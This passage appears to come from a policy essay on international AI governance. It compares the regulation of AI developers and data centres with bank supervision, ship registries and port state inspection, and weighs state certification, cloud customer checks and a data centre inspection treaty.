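Refusing entry is a weaker threat in AI than in banking. A bank usually needs a licence in each country where it wants to take deposits, whereas an AI developer refused by one host country can train in another and sell to customers in both. AI supervisors may also be unable to wait for regular reports, as bank supervisors do for accounts, because a training run may finish in 90 days. Bank supervisors also have long-established measures of capital and liquidity, but there is no comparable measure of a model's safety.

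Governments have an incentive to supervise their own banks because a collapse hurts local depositors and taxpayers. But the harm from an AI model may fall mostly on other countries, so a home state that profits from its developers might be more lenient with them than with its banks.

### Flags of convenience

A ship has the nationality of the state where its owner registers it. This state, called the flag state, has the main duty to enforce safety rules on board. Open registries accept foreign-owned ships with few conditions, which lets owners choose a flag for its low costs or light regulation. Critics call these registries "flags of convenience".

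UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows that many ships are registered outside their owners' countries. At the start of 2026, the three largest registries were Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, with about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. According to To Vima, Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, of which 562 flew the Greek flag.

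The relocation argument predicts this when the basis for jurisdiction costs little to change. An AI rule that relied only on place of incorporation could produce similar registries for developers.

### Inspection in port

Countries can check visiting ships themselves instead of trusting the flag state. Under the Paris MoU, an agreement among the maritime authorities of Canada and most European coastal states, inspectors board foreign ships in port and can detain unsafe ones. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025, which led to 688 detentions and 19 bans from the region's ports. Members share inspection results and rank flags by detention record, so they can concentrate on riskier ships.

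| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% |

The three largest open registries are all on the Paris MoU's "white list" of better-performing flags. Open registration therefore does not necessarily lead to dangerous ships, perhaps because owners want a flag that attracts fewer inspections. But the list is based only on ships that call at the region's ports, and owners may send their worst ships elsewhere.

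Some ships pass through members' coastal waters without entering a port, so they escape inspection. Others use false flags or fraudulent certificates. World Ports' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* links the growth of this "shadow fleet" to sanctions and tighter regulation. Strict rules can therefore push the owners most determined to avoid them out of the system.

A data centre resembles a ship in port, because inspectors can enter it and the host state can stop its work. But inspectors can see a cracked hull, whereas they cannot tell whether a model is dangerous by looking at racks of chips. A ship also returns to port many times, while a developer may use a data centre for one training run and then leave with the model.

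A market state also resembles a port state in that both control something the company wants. A large developer can't easily give up all of Europe's customers, just as a shipowner can't easily avoid all of Europe's ports. But a market state lacks this leverage over a developer that keeps its model for internal use, as a port state does over a ship that never enters port.

### Certifying states instead of companies

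*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system based partly on international oversight of shipping, aviation and money laundering. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states that adopted and enforced them. Certified states would ban imports of products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips to those states.

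One version of the standards would require each state to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The suggested thresholds were 10^24 FLOP for models and 1,000 chips for data centres. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could train a model above the FLOP threshold, since it could complete about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. The model threshold is a hundredth of the one in the American state laws, but regulators would be expected to update it.

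The system would combine all three anchors. In the five-country example, country A would license the developer and country D would license the data centre. Country E would admit the model only if both A and D were certified.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. When a country breaks an agreement, other states normally have to agree to punish it, and each may leave that to the rest. Under this proposal, a member that refused to apply the bans would lose its own certificate. But if a few countries with large markets left, others might follow.

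As evidence that such systems work, the proposal reports that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a huge increase in passengers. Safer aircraft must explain much of that improvement. The proposal also reports that 76% of countries complied with the international money-laundering recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but acknowledges that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

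The import ban would be difficult to apply. Customs officers can check a ship's certificates, but a product may contain code from several AI models with no visible trace of them. The ban would work best on direct access to a model, where the seller is known.

### Customer checks and a data centre treaty

Governments could instead require cloud operators to identify their customers and report large training runs, as the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. This would need no new international organisation, but it would not cover developers that own their chips unless they had to report their own training runs.

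A third approach is a treaty under which states register large data centres and admit international inspectors. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks countries' declarations about nuclear material. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews international proposals and recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry of AI chips with unique hardware identifiers, which could help inspectors notice undeclared sites.

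| | Certification of states | Customer checks | Data centre treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers and operators report to national regulators | Operators report to their home or host state | Member states declare their data centres |
| Who inspects | National regulators inspect companies, and the organisation audits states | Operators check customers, and a regulator checks operators | International inspectors visit the sites |
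| Who can stop a run | The national regulators | The operator, on its own or on a state's order | The host state, after a report from inspectors |
| If one state refuses | It loses access to members' markets and perhaps to chips | Developers can rent from operators there | Inspectors cannot enter, so members must use trade measures or go to the UN Security Council |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would instead have to subject the leading powers to inspection, since the United States and China hold about 82% of AI computing power. Both also have a veto in the Security Council.

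Inspectors might also learn a developer's technical secrets. Trager and colleagues would therefore let national regulators supervise their own companies, but other states would then have to trust a government that may want its own developers to win. A treaty could reduce the problem by letting foreign inspectors count chips and measure their use, while the home state examined the model.

### Duplicated duties and unequal power

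Developers could object that several regulators would ask for the same tests. Home and host supervisors could avoid this by agreeing on which of them should lead, as the 1992 banking standards allow. China accepts foreign flight crew licences if they meet international minimum standards. A host state could likewise accept the home state's safety assessment and keep its own power to act in an emergency.

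The concentration of American power is a harder objection. The United States could use its control over chips to punish a state that refused to join. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, other governments also have reason to fear that the United States would use such a system for its own ends.

The United States might not qualify for a certificate, because the licensing version would require approval before training and neither federal nor state law in the United States requires that. Other members would then have to ban American AI products that their companies depend on, or lower the standard until the United States met it. Neither option seems likely to produce strict oversight.

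Models could harm states without frontier companies, and those states could lose trade if they failed an audit. Trager and colleagues suggest giving them seats on the organisation's board and letting its staff monitor companies for states that cannot afford their own experts. Such help has a precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan after an international audit of the country in 2016.

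These states could also act together, as the members of the Paris MoU do. A developer might leave one small market to avoid a safety rule, but it would lose far more by leaving 20 such markets that applied the same rule and shared their findings. The states would still need the home or host state's cooperation to examine a training run before the model went on sale.
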